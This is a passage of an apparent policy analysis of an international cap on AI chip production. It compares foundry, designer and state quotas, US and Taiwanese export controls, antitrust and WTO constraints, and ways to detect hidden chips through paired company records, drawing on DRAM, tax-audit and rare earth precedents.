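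The agreement can't account for the whole $1.2 billion profit, because demand did surge. But demand wasn't the only thing keeping prices high. American DRAM prices stayed well above the official minimums even as MITI intervened less from 1989, after a trade panel had ruled against some of Japan's measures, and Irwin accepts that there is evidence of tacit collusion.

EPROMs, another type of memory chip, had the same kind of minimum prices but no price bubble. American companies had never left that market, and Japan's share was much smaller. This fits Flamm's account, because a cartel must control most of the market to work. The comparison isn't decisive, since the computer boom may not have increased demand for EPROMs as much.

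The two economists agree that the companies gained. MITI charged nothing for the right to produce, so the companies kept the extra profit. The economists disagree more about how much buyers lost. According to the review, Flamm argues that equipment makers and consumers lost much more than producers gained, whereas the losses and gains are almost equal in Hufbauer and Elliott's figures.

The resemblance to AI chips is strongest where a state guides the output of a few companies that dominate the world market. If Taiwan or the United States handed out free quotas, its companies would probably keep the rent, as Japan's did. They might also learn to restrict output together and keep doing so after the treaty ended. Prices could rise much more than in 1988, because a cap that allowed only enough production to replace old chips would cut output by half or more, compared with the 10% cut that MITI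 recommended.

But Japan's memory makers both designed and manufactured their own chips. No foundry and designer had to divide the $1.2 billion, so the case can't show whether TSMC or Nvidia would gain more. DRAM was also a standard product, and a computer maker could replace a Japanese chip with a Korean one fairly easily. Customers whose software is written for Nvidia's chips would find it harder to switch, so the companies that hold quotas, or supply those that do, could collect the rent for longer.

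## Which governments gain leverage from each assignment?

In 1986, the US government could work through a single Japanese ministry to raise the price of Japanese memory chips, because the companies and most of their factories were in Japan. No government has that kind of control over AI chips, because the leading designers are mostly American, TSMC's advanced plants are mostly in Taiwan, and TSMC's main competitors have plants in South Korea and the United States.

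| Quota holder | Government that can give it orders | Who else can put pressure on it |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, for its plants in Taiwan | Taiwan | United States, through export rules and tariffs |
| TSMC, for its plants in Arizona | United States | Taiwan, through the parent company |
| Samsung | South Korea, and the United States for the Texas plants | United States, through export rules |
| Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | United States | Taiwan, which could hold up their chips |
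| Huawei and SMIC | China | United States and its allies, by withholding chipmaking machines |

A foundry quota would likely give both Taiwan and the United States leverage over who gets most of the world's AI chips, because TSMC dominates advanced fabrication and American law also reaches its plants in Taiwan.

### How Washington controls chips made abroad

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can treat a foreign product as if it were American because of the technology behind it. The rule has several versions. Suppose TSMC makes a chip as fast as an H100 in Taiwan, and the buyer wants it for a data center in Malaysia. The version for AI chips then works in four steps:

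1. *The chip.* The rule covers chips on a US control list. Any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 is on the list, along with some slower ones. This chip has a TPP of 15,824.
2. *The technology.* The chip must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as circuit design programs, or come from a plant with an essential machine that is itself such a product. One machine is enough, and every advanced fab has many.
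3. *The destination.* Some versions apply only to particular countries or buyers. This one applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept it that way.
4. *The license.* The chip now falls under American export rules although it has never been in the United States. Whether the seller needs a license depends on the destination and the user. For Malaysia, it generally does.

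Washington used a version of this rule against Huawei in 2020. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, then its second-largest customer, and ended shipments that September, although no Taiwanese law required it to.

The rules can also apply after a chip is sold. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a license if they know AI chips will go into a data center that supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also covers people who later resell the chips or change their use, even if they had no part in the original sale.

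Washington could probably enforce much of a production cap without a treaty. The Commerce Department could require a license for every AI chip TSMC shipped abroad and stop issuing licenses when the total reached the cap. It would also need import limits for chips going to the United States, which export rules don't cover. TSMC could still make chips and store them, but it would have little reason to.

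Washington can block a shipment, but the rule doesn't let it order TSMC to start a wafer or to make Nvidia's chips before AMD's. Taiwan could pass a law letting its own government give such orders. An American threat to cut TSMC off from American machines is not very credible except in a serious dispute, because it would also deprive Nvidia and Google of most of their chips. The rule would also stop applying to foundries that learned to do without American tools.

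China's fabs are trying to do without American machines but still have many, so on paper the US rule on chips made with those machines also covers SMIC's AI chips. No Chinese official will enforce it, but Washington can threaten buyers in other countries. According to Fudan University, General Prohibition 10 forbids people in any country to take part in a transaction they know involves an item exported in violation of US rules.

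A foundry quota would give Taipei less control than the location of TSMC's fabs suggests, because Washington could also block most of the company's output.

### Taiwan's own export controls

Taiwan has been slower than the United States to restrict AI chip exports. In June 2026, sending AI chips to China without permission was still not a crime in Taiwan, according to the Bloomberg report *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (Taipei Times, 2026). Officials could warn sellers that they might be breaking American rules, but prosecutors had to charge smugglers with other offenses, such as falsifying documents. Taiwanese companies had needed a permit to supply Huawei or SMIC since 2025, but the government had no general ban on AI chip sales to China.

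Taiwan was considering tighter export controls on AI chips that would cover all customers in China and would probably apply to chips above a performance threshold, as American controls do (TrendForce's *Taiwan Reportedly Mulls Tighter AI Chip Export Rules on China Beyond Huawei* (2026)). In October, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed that Taiwan would add AI servers and the latest chips to its control list. Smugglers would face up to five years in prison and a fine of around $92,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

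The controls don't appear to have taken effect. On December 6, the economy ministry said it was still studying them and discussing its plans with companies (Stan 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*). Meanwhile, prosecutors are using existing laws. In August they charged nine people, some of whom worked for Nvidia or Super Micro. The defendants allegedly falsified documents to get 74 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips to China through Japan and Indonesia. Customs officers stopped another 56 servers from leaving Taiwan.

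Taiwan is tightening its export controls partly because it promised Washington it would. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, signed in February 2026 by the American Institute in Taiwan and TECRO, the two sides' unofficial embassies, commits Taiwan to align its controls with American ones, especially the foreign direct product rule. Taiwan must also be able to prosecute violations as crimes. Washington will consider how well Taiwan has complied when deciding on tariff exceptions. The agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their internal procedures, which for Taiwan include legislative review, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

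In November, Taiwan's economy ministry was planning to align local rules with the US foreign direct product rule (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). This would give Taiwan more power to police its own companies but less freedom to differ from the United States. If the United States enforced a cap through export licenses, Taiwan would already have promised to match rules that limited its largest company. Some people in Taiwan want to keep more discretion. A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) argued against automatically adopting every American decision to blacklist a company.

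Taipei has also been hesitant to use chips as a diplomatic weapon. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of Taiwan's de facto embassy there, then reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister said Taiwan didn't want to weaponize semiconductors but would respond if others harmed its interests.

### Duty-free quotas for building in America

The United States already has a plan for using quotas to bargain with foreign chipmakers. It wants to put duties on imported chips under Section 232, a national security provision in American trade law. In a January 2026 deal, it offered Taiwanese companies duty-free quotas that depend on how much they build in the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* gives the terms:

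- While a company is building a plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the duty. It pays a reduced rate on anything above that.
- Once the plant is finished, the company may import 1.5 times its new American capacity duty-free.

A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could thus import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month during construction, but only 30,000 afterward. The drop gives it a reason to start another plant.

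The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* cites an estimate by the Bernstein analyst Mark Li that all of TSMC's exports from Taiwan would be duty-free once 40% of its capacity was in the United States. The number follows from the 1.5 multiple. If u is the American share of capacity and everything else is in Taiwan, the quota covers all of Taiwan's output when:

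1.5 × u = 1 − u, so u = 0.4

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. TSMC is far from that. By the early 2030s it plans to have 30% of its most advanced capacity in the United States, which equals only about 10% of its current total capacity. If 10% of TSMC's production were in America, the quota would cover a sixth of what it made in Taiwan.

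The quotas were still only a promise in June 2026, because Washington hadn't issued the duties. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, wanted to settle the quotas and a list of exemptions before the duties were issued, and said the duties should come as late as possible until then (CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026)). In January, the United States had imposed only a 25% duty on certain chips meant to be shipped abroad, which Malay Mail (2026) calls a key step in allowing Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China.

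The threat may have worked anyway. Lutnick said Taiwanese chipmakers that didn't build in America would face 100% tariffs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* attributes TSMC's pledge to invest $165 billion in America largely to the tariff threat, and the company now plans up to 12 fabs in Arizona, twice as many as it planned in early 2025. But Cheng said the $250 billion that Taiwanese companies promised under the deal reflected their existing expansion plans, so it is unclear how much the quotas themselves have added.

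These quotas limit duty-free imports, not production, and a company can exceed them by paying duty. They still suggest how Washington could bargain with a foundry that held a production quota. It could offer TSMC lower duties for reserving its quota for American designers, or for making more of its chips in Arizona. Taipei negotiated the January deal, but the benefits go to individual companies, so TSMC might accept terms that its government disliked.

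Many Taiwanese people fear that the United States would be less willing to defend the island if it no longer needed Taiwanese chips. A treaty that counted chips by country of manufacture would add to this fear, because each production line that TSMC moved to Arizona would shift quota, and the leverage that came with it, to the United States.

### What China would want

Beijing hasn't said who should hold AI chip quotas, but it clearly objects to American chip controls. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says all countries have equal rights to develop AI, and opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the supply chain. When Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused its ruling party of "kneeling" to the United States.

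An article from China's Fudan University makes a related argument about who profits. It describes a licensing system in which the United States designs the chips, sets the rules and "captures the rents". Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. In the same period, Washington approved advanced chips for a company there. The article also suggests that limits on the number and speed of chips sold abroad could keep America's competitors behind for a long time. It doesn't discuss production quotas, but its concern would probably extend to a cap that based each holder's share on past output.

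A foundry quota would stop Chinese chip designers from catching up. American rules largely prevent them from ordering AI chips from TSMC, so they would depend on SMIC and other domestic fabs, which would have small quotas. The one attraction for Beijing is that the quota for Taiwanese production would go to TSMC, a company, so China wouldn't have to treat Taiwan as a state.

Assigning quotas to designers would give Huawei and Alibaba's T-Head quotas of their own, but they would still need a foundry. If Huawei had a quota of 3 million H100-equivalents and Chinese fabs could make only 1 million for it, the other 2 million would be useless unless TSMC or Samsung could legally accept the order. China would probably demand that any foundry be allowed to fill any valid quota. The United States would then have to give up its main tool for limiting Chinese AI.

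State quotas would suit Beijing best. It could divide its share among Chinese companies without a foreign company's approval, and could bargain for a total based on population or future demand instead of past output. It already seems willing to accept fewer foreign chips to protect its own industry, judging by the H200s that reportedly piled up in Hong Kong. Inspections would be the hard part. A Fudan paper argues that American checks on foreign data centers would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty, and Beijing would surely object to American inspectors at SMIC on the same grounds. It might accept inspectors from a neutral body if they had equal access to TSMC and Intel.

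### When is a quota a cartel?

Companies that agree among themselves to limit output are usually breaking competition law, and in the United States their executives can go to prison for it. If TSMC, Samsung and Intel met to divide a cap on AI chips, a worthy purpose would probably not protect them.

A government order can protect companies that follow production quotas from antitrust liability. When Japan limited its car exports to the United States in 1981, its trade ministry gave each carmaker a quota, and the US attorney general advised that companies following such orders would probably not be violating antitrust law. European law similarly exempts conduct when the state requires it and leaves companies no choice.

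Companies that follow a quota may have to prove that they had no choice. American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers in 2005 for fixing prices and limiting exports. The companies replied that Chinese law had required it. They lost at trial and faced a judgment of about $147 million before an appeals court finally dismissed the case in 2021. A chip treaty should therefore require each member to pass a law that sets or approves the quotas and exempts companies that obey them from antitrust law. The exemption shouldn't cover anything else, such as an agreement on prices.

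Designers would need the same protection and would also have to be careful with the shared registry. If Nvidia could see AMD's orders there, the two could hold back production together without discussing it. Regulators should let a foundry see only whether an order fits within the customer's remaining quota.

### Trade law and the security exception

State orders solve the competition problem but create a trade law problem. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), bans most limits on exports other than taxes and duties. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory", so the ban applies to it even though it can't join most treaties.

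A production limit that treats domestic and foreign buyers alike isn't obviously an export restriction. But Taiwan exports nearly all its AI chips, so a complainant could argue that limiting production there amounts to limiting exports. A state that gave its own companies priority would be easier to challenge.

The closest precedent is a 1988 GATT panel ruling that arose from the 1986 semiconductor agreement. European governments complained that Japan was keeping up the price of chips sold outside the United States. Japan answered that it had only advised its companies. The panel rejected this defense after examining whether companies had strong enough reasons to follow the advice and whether the system depended essentially on government action. It found that the trade ministry had restricted exports, in violation of Article XI, through the combination of its production forecasts, its monitoring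 of costs and export prices, and its requests not to sell below cost. Delays of up to three months in issuing export licenses also violated the article.

Informal guidance is thus the worst way to run a quota, because it may break trade rules without protecting companies from an antitrust suit.

Governments could defend a chip cap under the GATT's security exception, Article XXI, which allows measures that a member considers necessary for its essential security interests in circumstances that include an "emergency in international relations" and supplying a military. In 2019, a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of the exception because relations with Ukraine had broken down. In 2022, other panels rejected it for American steel and aluminum tariffs because they found no emergency serious enough. The United States insists that panels have no right to judge its security interests, and said so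 again when China challenged its chip controls in 2022.

A cap signed by the United States and China would fit this exception poorly, since it would be a sign that relations between them had improved. They would have to argue that AI itself had created the emergency. It would be safer to get a waiver from the WTO's members, like the one they granted in 2003 for trade restrictions on diamonds that fund wars. A resolution of the UN Security Council would also help, because Article XXI protects action taken under the UN Charter to maintain peace.

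Trade law probably wouldn't stop a cap that the main powers wanted. The WTO's appeals body hasn't been able to hear cases since 2019, so a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing. Treaty members could also promise not to sue each other, though countries outside the treaty could still retaliate with tariffs.

### Who would prefer what

No government has publicly said who should hold the quotas, so these preferences are inferences from each one's interests.

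| Government | Likely preference | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Designer quotas, or state quotas that count chips by design | Its companies would hold most of the quota and could keep more of the rent |
| Taiwan | Foundry quotas | TSMC could hold one even if Taiwan couldn't sign the treaty |
| South Korea | Designer quotas | Designers could take their quotas from TSMC to Samsung |
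| China | State quotas with negotiated shares | It could support its own chipmakers and avoid depending on TSMC |
| Malaysia and other data center hosts | State quotas that count chips where they are installed | They have data centers but no leading designers or foundries |

South Korea's preference is the least certain. If the treaty limited each foundry's share, as American regulators do with crab processors, Samsung could get a much larger quota than it would based on past output alone. Seoul might then prefer foundry quotas.

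The United States could accept a foundry quota more easily than its preference for another assignment suggests, because it can already put pressure on TSMC. It would mainly lose money, since more of the rent would go to Taiwan. China would have more to lose, because most of the world's quota would go to a company that it can't order from freely and whose sales to China Washington can block.

State quotas are the option the two countries could most plausibly agree on, but they would still have to settle the shares. If the treaty counted each chip toward its designer's country, American companies would take about 25 million of the 30 million H100-equivalents in the earlier example, leaving 5 million for China and everyone else. Beijing would almost certainly want more, and any extra would have to come mainly from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD.

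## When does cheating pay, and can two sets of records stop it?

Once governments had settled the shares, every quota holder would have a reason to exceed its own. In the earlier bargaining example, a foundry that held the quota collected $22,500 of scarcity rent per chip, so a hidden chip might be worth about as much to it. Economists usually treat such cheating as a gamble, which doesn't pay when:

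chance of detection × penalty per excess chip > gain per excess chip

If a foundry gains $22,500 a chip by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $45,000 a chip to deter it. The penalty is everything the foundry loses if inspectors catch it, so half could be confiscated profit and half a fine. If inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, the penalty must exceed $225,000 a chip, more than six times the chip's price.

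Suppose a foundry hid 315,000 good dies by understating its yield, as in the H100 example. It would gain about $7.1 billion, so at a 50% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed $14.2 billion to deter it. TSMC could pay that with roughly half of its operating profit from the third quarter of 2026, which was about $27 billion.

### What each holder has to lose

These calculations leave out the effect of hidden chips on prices. Suppose 1% more chips lowers the price by 0.8%, or $280 on a $35,000 chip. A foundry that held the whole quota of 1 million chips would gain $225 million from 10,000 hidden chips but lose $280 million on the million it sold openly. A foundry with a tenth of the quota would gain the same amount from 10,000 hidden chips but lose only $28 million. A smaller foundry such as Samsung could therefore have more reason to cheat than TSMC.

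Foundries are in some ways easy to punish, because they can't move their fabs out of a government's reach. A fab costs tens of billions of dollars and needs a steady supply of spare parts, which governments could withhold. Foundries also depend on customers who plan chips years ahead and would avoid a supplier that inspectors might shut down.

Regulators could also cut a cheat's future quota. If they have a 50% chance of catching the cheat and the rent per chip stays the same, they must cut next year's quota by more than two chips for every excess chip this year to make cheating unprofitable. If the treaty has only an 80% chance of lasting until then, they must cut it by more than 2.5.

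This penalty works badly against a sole supplier. In the earlier example, TSMC lost nothing by making 10% fewer chips if the price rose by 8%. A 10% cut in its quota might therefore barely hurt TSMC, while its customers paid more for fewer chips. Regulators could give the lost quota to Samsung or Intel, but designers would need a year or more to adapt their chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could, as a last resort, halt production of new AI chips, because so few plants make them. They assess only whether this is technically feasible. Because production is so concentrated, a halt at TSMC would also be very expensive for nearly every designer. A financial penalty would be better, since production could continue. TSMC could deposit, say, $15 billion with a neutral body before it received any quota, and forfeit the deposit if inspectors found hidden chips.

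Nvidia could also pay a large fine, and it would have years of future rent to lose. A small designer might have neither the money nor the future rent. Suppose a company with $5 million in assets gets 2,000 chips beyond its quota and earns $20,500 on each, the designer's share in the two-foundry example, for a total gain of $41 million. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty would have to exceed $82 million to deter this, but the owners could take the money out and dissolve the company. Regulators could demand a deposit from small designers too, though a genuine startup might struggle to raise $82 million before it had sold a chip. Making the parent company and its owners liable would cost honest newcomers less.

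A state may face no court, and if it wants the extra chips for its military, nobody can put a dollar value on its gain. Other members could deduct the excess from its next quota, but Kazakhstan's failure to make its oil cuts suggests that the state might ignore the deduction. The other members could also produce more chips themselves, which would hurt the cheating state but would also destroy the cap.

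States can also punish cheating by restricting trade. In April 2025, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and jet engines. Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, a paper for the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that magnet exports fell sharply for two months and some foreign manufacturers suspended production. But China's magnet exports for the full year were little affected, and the controls accelerated foreign efforts to find other suppliers. Trade restrictions can hurt another state quickly, but the threat weakens as that state finds alternatives.

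### Matching the records

Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection. A treaty could raise that chance by requiring several companies to report the same chips. The foundry would report the good dies it produced, the packager the chips it finished, and the designer the chips it received. Governments would report national totals.

Suppose a foundry sends one product to its own packaging plant, and each chip needs one processor die and five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The records at the end of the year look like this:

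| Record | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies sent to packaging | Foundry | 1,000,000 |
| Dies ruined in packaging | Foundry's packaging plant | 30,000 |
| Finished chips delivered | Foundry's packaging plant | 970,000 |
| Chips received | Designer | 1,030,000 |
| Memory stacks supplied | Memory makers | 5,300,000 |
| Finished chips declared | Foundry's government | 970,000 |

The designer has received 60,000 more chips than the packaging plant delivered. 1,000,000 dies can't have made 1,030,000 chips, so at least one report is false. The memory records help to identify which, because the foundry's figures account for at most 5 million stacks, whereas 1,030,000 good chips and 30,000 ruined ones would use 5.3 million. The foundry has probably hidden 60,000 dies.

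The three records that support the lower figure are not independent. One company runs both the fab and the packaging plant, and its government may have copied the company's number. Inspectors should give more weight to two matching records from companies with different owners.

Even honest records won't match perfectly, because chips that leave a packaging plant on December 30 may reach the designer in January. If inspectors ignored differences of up to 1%, companies could hide 300,000 chips under a cap of 30 million. Matching serial numbers would let inspectors set aside the late deliveries and look for the chips that never arrived.

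### When both sides gain from the same lie

In the example, the designer reported its chips honestly. Under a cap it might prefer not to, because every hidden chip is one more to sell. The foundry and designer together gain $25,000 of rent on it and can divide the money as they like. Deterring both requires:

chance of detection × (foundry's penalty + designer's penalty) > joint gain

At a 50% chance of detection, the combined penalty must exceed $50,000. The $45,000 calculated earlier would no longer be enough if only the foundry paid it, because the designer could offer the foundry more than its expected penalty of $22,500 for a hidden chip.

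A treaty could also reward a designer for exposing the foundry. The reward would have to exceed the whole $25,000 a chip to be sure of outbidding the foundry, and regulators could pay it from the foundry's fine. They should pay only for chips they had physically examined, or designers might invent violations.

Large companies would find such a secret hard to keep. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, model tax evasion by employers and workers. If the two sides could collude without difficulty, reports from employers would be useless. But in a firm with many employees and accurate business records, any one employee can reveal the fraud. If 200 people at a foundry knew about hidden chips and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting them, the chance that at least one would do so is:

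1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and staff interviews to be effective for checking claims about chip production. These methods would probably help less if a state had ordered the cheating, because employees might fear prison or think they were serving their country.

Paired records also fail when one company keeps both, as Samsung would if it designed, made and installed its own AI chips. Inspectors would then need evidence from outsiders, such as its blank-wafer suppliers. Huawei and SMIC are separate companies, but a government that wanted more chips could tell them both what to record.

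### Evidence from tax audits

Tax authorities have long used paired records. An employer reports a worker's wages, and the authority compares the figure with the worker's tax return. The two sides often have opposite interests, since wages reduce the employer's taxable profit but increase the worker's taxable income.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, tested how well this works in Denmark. From a representative sample of over 40,000 people who filed tax returns, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and none of the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

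The audits found that people had failed to declare only about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks or other third parties reported, but around 40% of the income that no third party reported. Previous audits and threatening letters made people declare more of the income that no third party reported, but had no detectable effect on how much they declared of the rest.

The experiment assigned audits and letters at random, but not third-party reporting, so some of the gap could reflect differences between wages and, for example, small-business income. The gap is still so large that the second record probably explains much of it.

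For chips, the result suggests that inspectors should focus on numbers that only one company knows, such as a foundry's yield or its stock of unpackaged dies. Designers can confirm how many chips they received but not how many good dies the foundry kept.

Studies in other countries have found weaknesses in paired records. *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees* (2018) used random audits among 2,462 Norwegian firms. Firms chosen for audit later reported 18% more wages than the control group, which suggests that employers and workers had been hiding pay together. The effect was stronger in small firms, as the model of Kleven, Kreiner and Saez predicts. A small chip designer with a friendly packager would deserve closer attention for the same reason.

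Two records also achieve little if nobody acts on a mismatch. In *What Makes a Tax Evader?*, Bergolo, Leites and colleagues (2020) studied 151,565 wage earners in Uruguay who filed tax returns. Although employers had sent their own figures to the tax authority, 15.5% of these people reported less than they had earned. Only 3.9% reported too much, so random mistakes can't explain the pattern.

In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority sent notices to firms whose reported revenue looked too low. Most firms didn't respond. Those that did reported more revenue, matching the authority's estimate if the notice included one. But they also increased their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the government collected little more tax.

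A chip designer could use the same trick. If regulators asked about 60,000 missing chips, it could admit receiving them but claim to have scrapped 57,600. Under a treaty that gave credit for destroyed chips, that claim would erase most of the violation. Inspectors should therefore ask for the designer's full accounts before revealing what they know, and give credit only for chips they have watched being destroyed.

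### China's two rare earth quotas

China sets annual rare earth quotas for both mining and smelting, the stage at which companies separate the metals. By Sanderson's figures, the 2024 quotas were 270,000 tonnes for mining and 254,000 for smelting. If a smelter processed more ore than the legal mines had supplied, the excess would be evidence of illegal mining.

For years, large amounts of rare earths escaped China's quota system. Industry estimates from the mid-2010s put illegal output at around 40,000 tonnes a year, against a mining quota of 105,000, which would have put total output almost 40% above the limit. A 2012 Chinese government white paper reported that between 2006 and 2008, foreign customs offices recorded 35 to 59% more rare earths arriving from China than Chinese customs recorded leaving. These figures are rough, and the customs gap measures smuggling rather than production.

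More recent estimates are of little use for measuring illegal output. The US Geological Survey puts Chinese production in 2025 at 270,000 tonnes, exactly equal to the 2024 mining quota. The estimate was probably based on that quota, so it can't show how far producers exceeded it. China also kept its 2025 quotas secret, so outsiders can't compare production with them. A chip treaty should require members to publish their quotas, or at least disclose them to each other.

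Until August 2025, the smelting quota covered only Chinese ore. A smelter could have described illegally mined Chinese ore as an import from Myanmar, and inspectors who compared the two quotas might have found nothing wrong. China imported about 101,000 tonnes of rare earth products in 2025, even after a 24% fall, so there was plenty of foreign material to make such a claim believable. The equivalent in a chip treaty would be a packaging plant that received dies from a country outside the agreement, so its records should cover every die, wherever it came from.

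China has tightened enforcement in several steps:

- *October 2024.* New regulations allowed only designated companies to mine and smelt rare earths, and introduced a system for tracing products, according to the IEA's *Regulations on the Management of Rare Earths*.
- *August 2025.* The government brought imported ore under the quotas. MLex's *China tightens rare earth controls with imported minerals quotas, traceability rules* (2025) reports that companies must file monthly reports on where their products go. Violators can lose part of the next year's quota, pay a fine or lose their license.
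- *April 2026.* The industry ministry published a draft scale of penalties, as MLex's *China clarifies rare earth penalty benchmarks, tightening traceability enforcement* (2026) describes. A company less than 10% over its quota could pay up to five times its illegal gains, and one more than 30% over could lose its business license, according to *China tightens grip on rare earths with strict enforcement rules*. The draft also covers companies that misreport their product flows.
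- *July 2026.* The commerce ministry began offering possible rewards for tips from named sources about illegal mineral exports, and lighter penalties for exporters that report themselves (Global Times' *China improves reporting system for strategic mineral export control violations* (2026)). These measures apply to export controls, not production quotas.

Under the deterrence condition, a fine of five times the gain deters cheating if the chance of detection is above 20%. But officials could set a lower fine, and the threat to revoke a license may not be credible. Since 2024, only two state-backed groups, China Northern Rare Earth and China Rare Earth Group, have been eligible for quotas. If Beijing closed either of them, it would lose much of the supply its own manufacturers need.

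The consolidation also makes it less useful to compare records from the two stages. Officials have fewer companies to watch, but each group can now report on both its mines and its smelters. The same problem arises with TSMC, which is both a foundry and a packager.

Sanderson takes rising prices since 2025 as a sign that the quotas are keeping supply under control. That is plausible, but imports from Myanmar and the United States also fell that year, which would have raised prices even if companies had ignored the quotas. China's experience is therefore good evidence of how producers can get around a two-stage quota, but it offers little evidence yet that the recent reforms have stopped them.

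### Three combined designs

A chip treaty could make one party responsible for the quota and require another to report on the same chips. No government has tried any of these designs for chips, so the comparison below is an inference from the tasks involved.

| Design | Added cost | New disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry quota with designer reporting | Reports and sample audits at perhaps a few dozen designers | Whether returned or faulty chips count, and whether a designer has understated a chip's speed |
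| Designer quota with foundry reporting | A shared order registry, as well as inspections of fabs and packaging plants | Which designer owns a batch, and who is responsible when yield is higher than expected |
| National quota with both | All of these checks, plus national agencies and comparisons of trade records | Which state's quota a chip uses, and which company records the state must hand over |

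Adding designer reports to a foundry quota would probably cost the least, because designers already record the chips they receive and pay for. If Nvidia returned 20,000 faulty chips and TSMC wanted that part of its quota back, inspectors would have to confirm that the chips didn't work and watch TSMC destroy them. The bigger weakness is that Nvidia would want extra chips as much as TSMC did, so Nvidia would also have to face a penalty for failing to report them.

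With a designer quota, regulators couldn't save money by inspecting foundries less, because they would rely on the foundries' reports to check the designers. But a foundry could guarantee the payment of penalties. If TSMC were liable for any chips it made without a valid quota, the owners of a small designer could no longer avoid the penalty by dissolving the company. In the two-foundry example, the foundry's share of the rent is $4,500 a chip, so at a 50% chance of detection a penalty above $9,000 would remove its reason to cheat, unless the designer secretly paid it to. Preventing such a side payment would still require the combined penalty of more than $50,000. TSMC might also respond to the liability by refusing small customers or demanding large deposits from them.

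A national quota with both reports would add police and court powers, and let states compare their trade records. If Taiwan's exports didn't match America's imports, the treaty's administrators could provisionally count the higher figure, which would give both governments a reason to settle the difference quickly.

But a government that received both reports first could change them to match. Companies should therefore send their records to the treaty's registry and their own government at the same time. The US and Chinese governments would probably both object for reasons of secrecy, especially for chips that went to their militaries.
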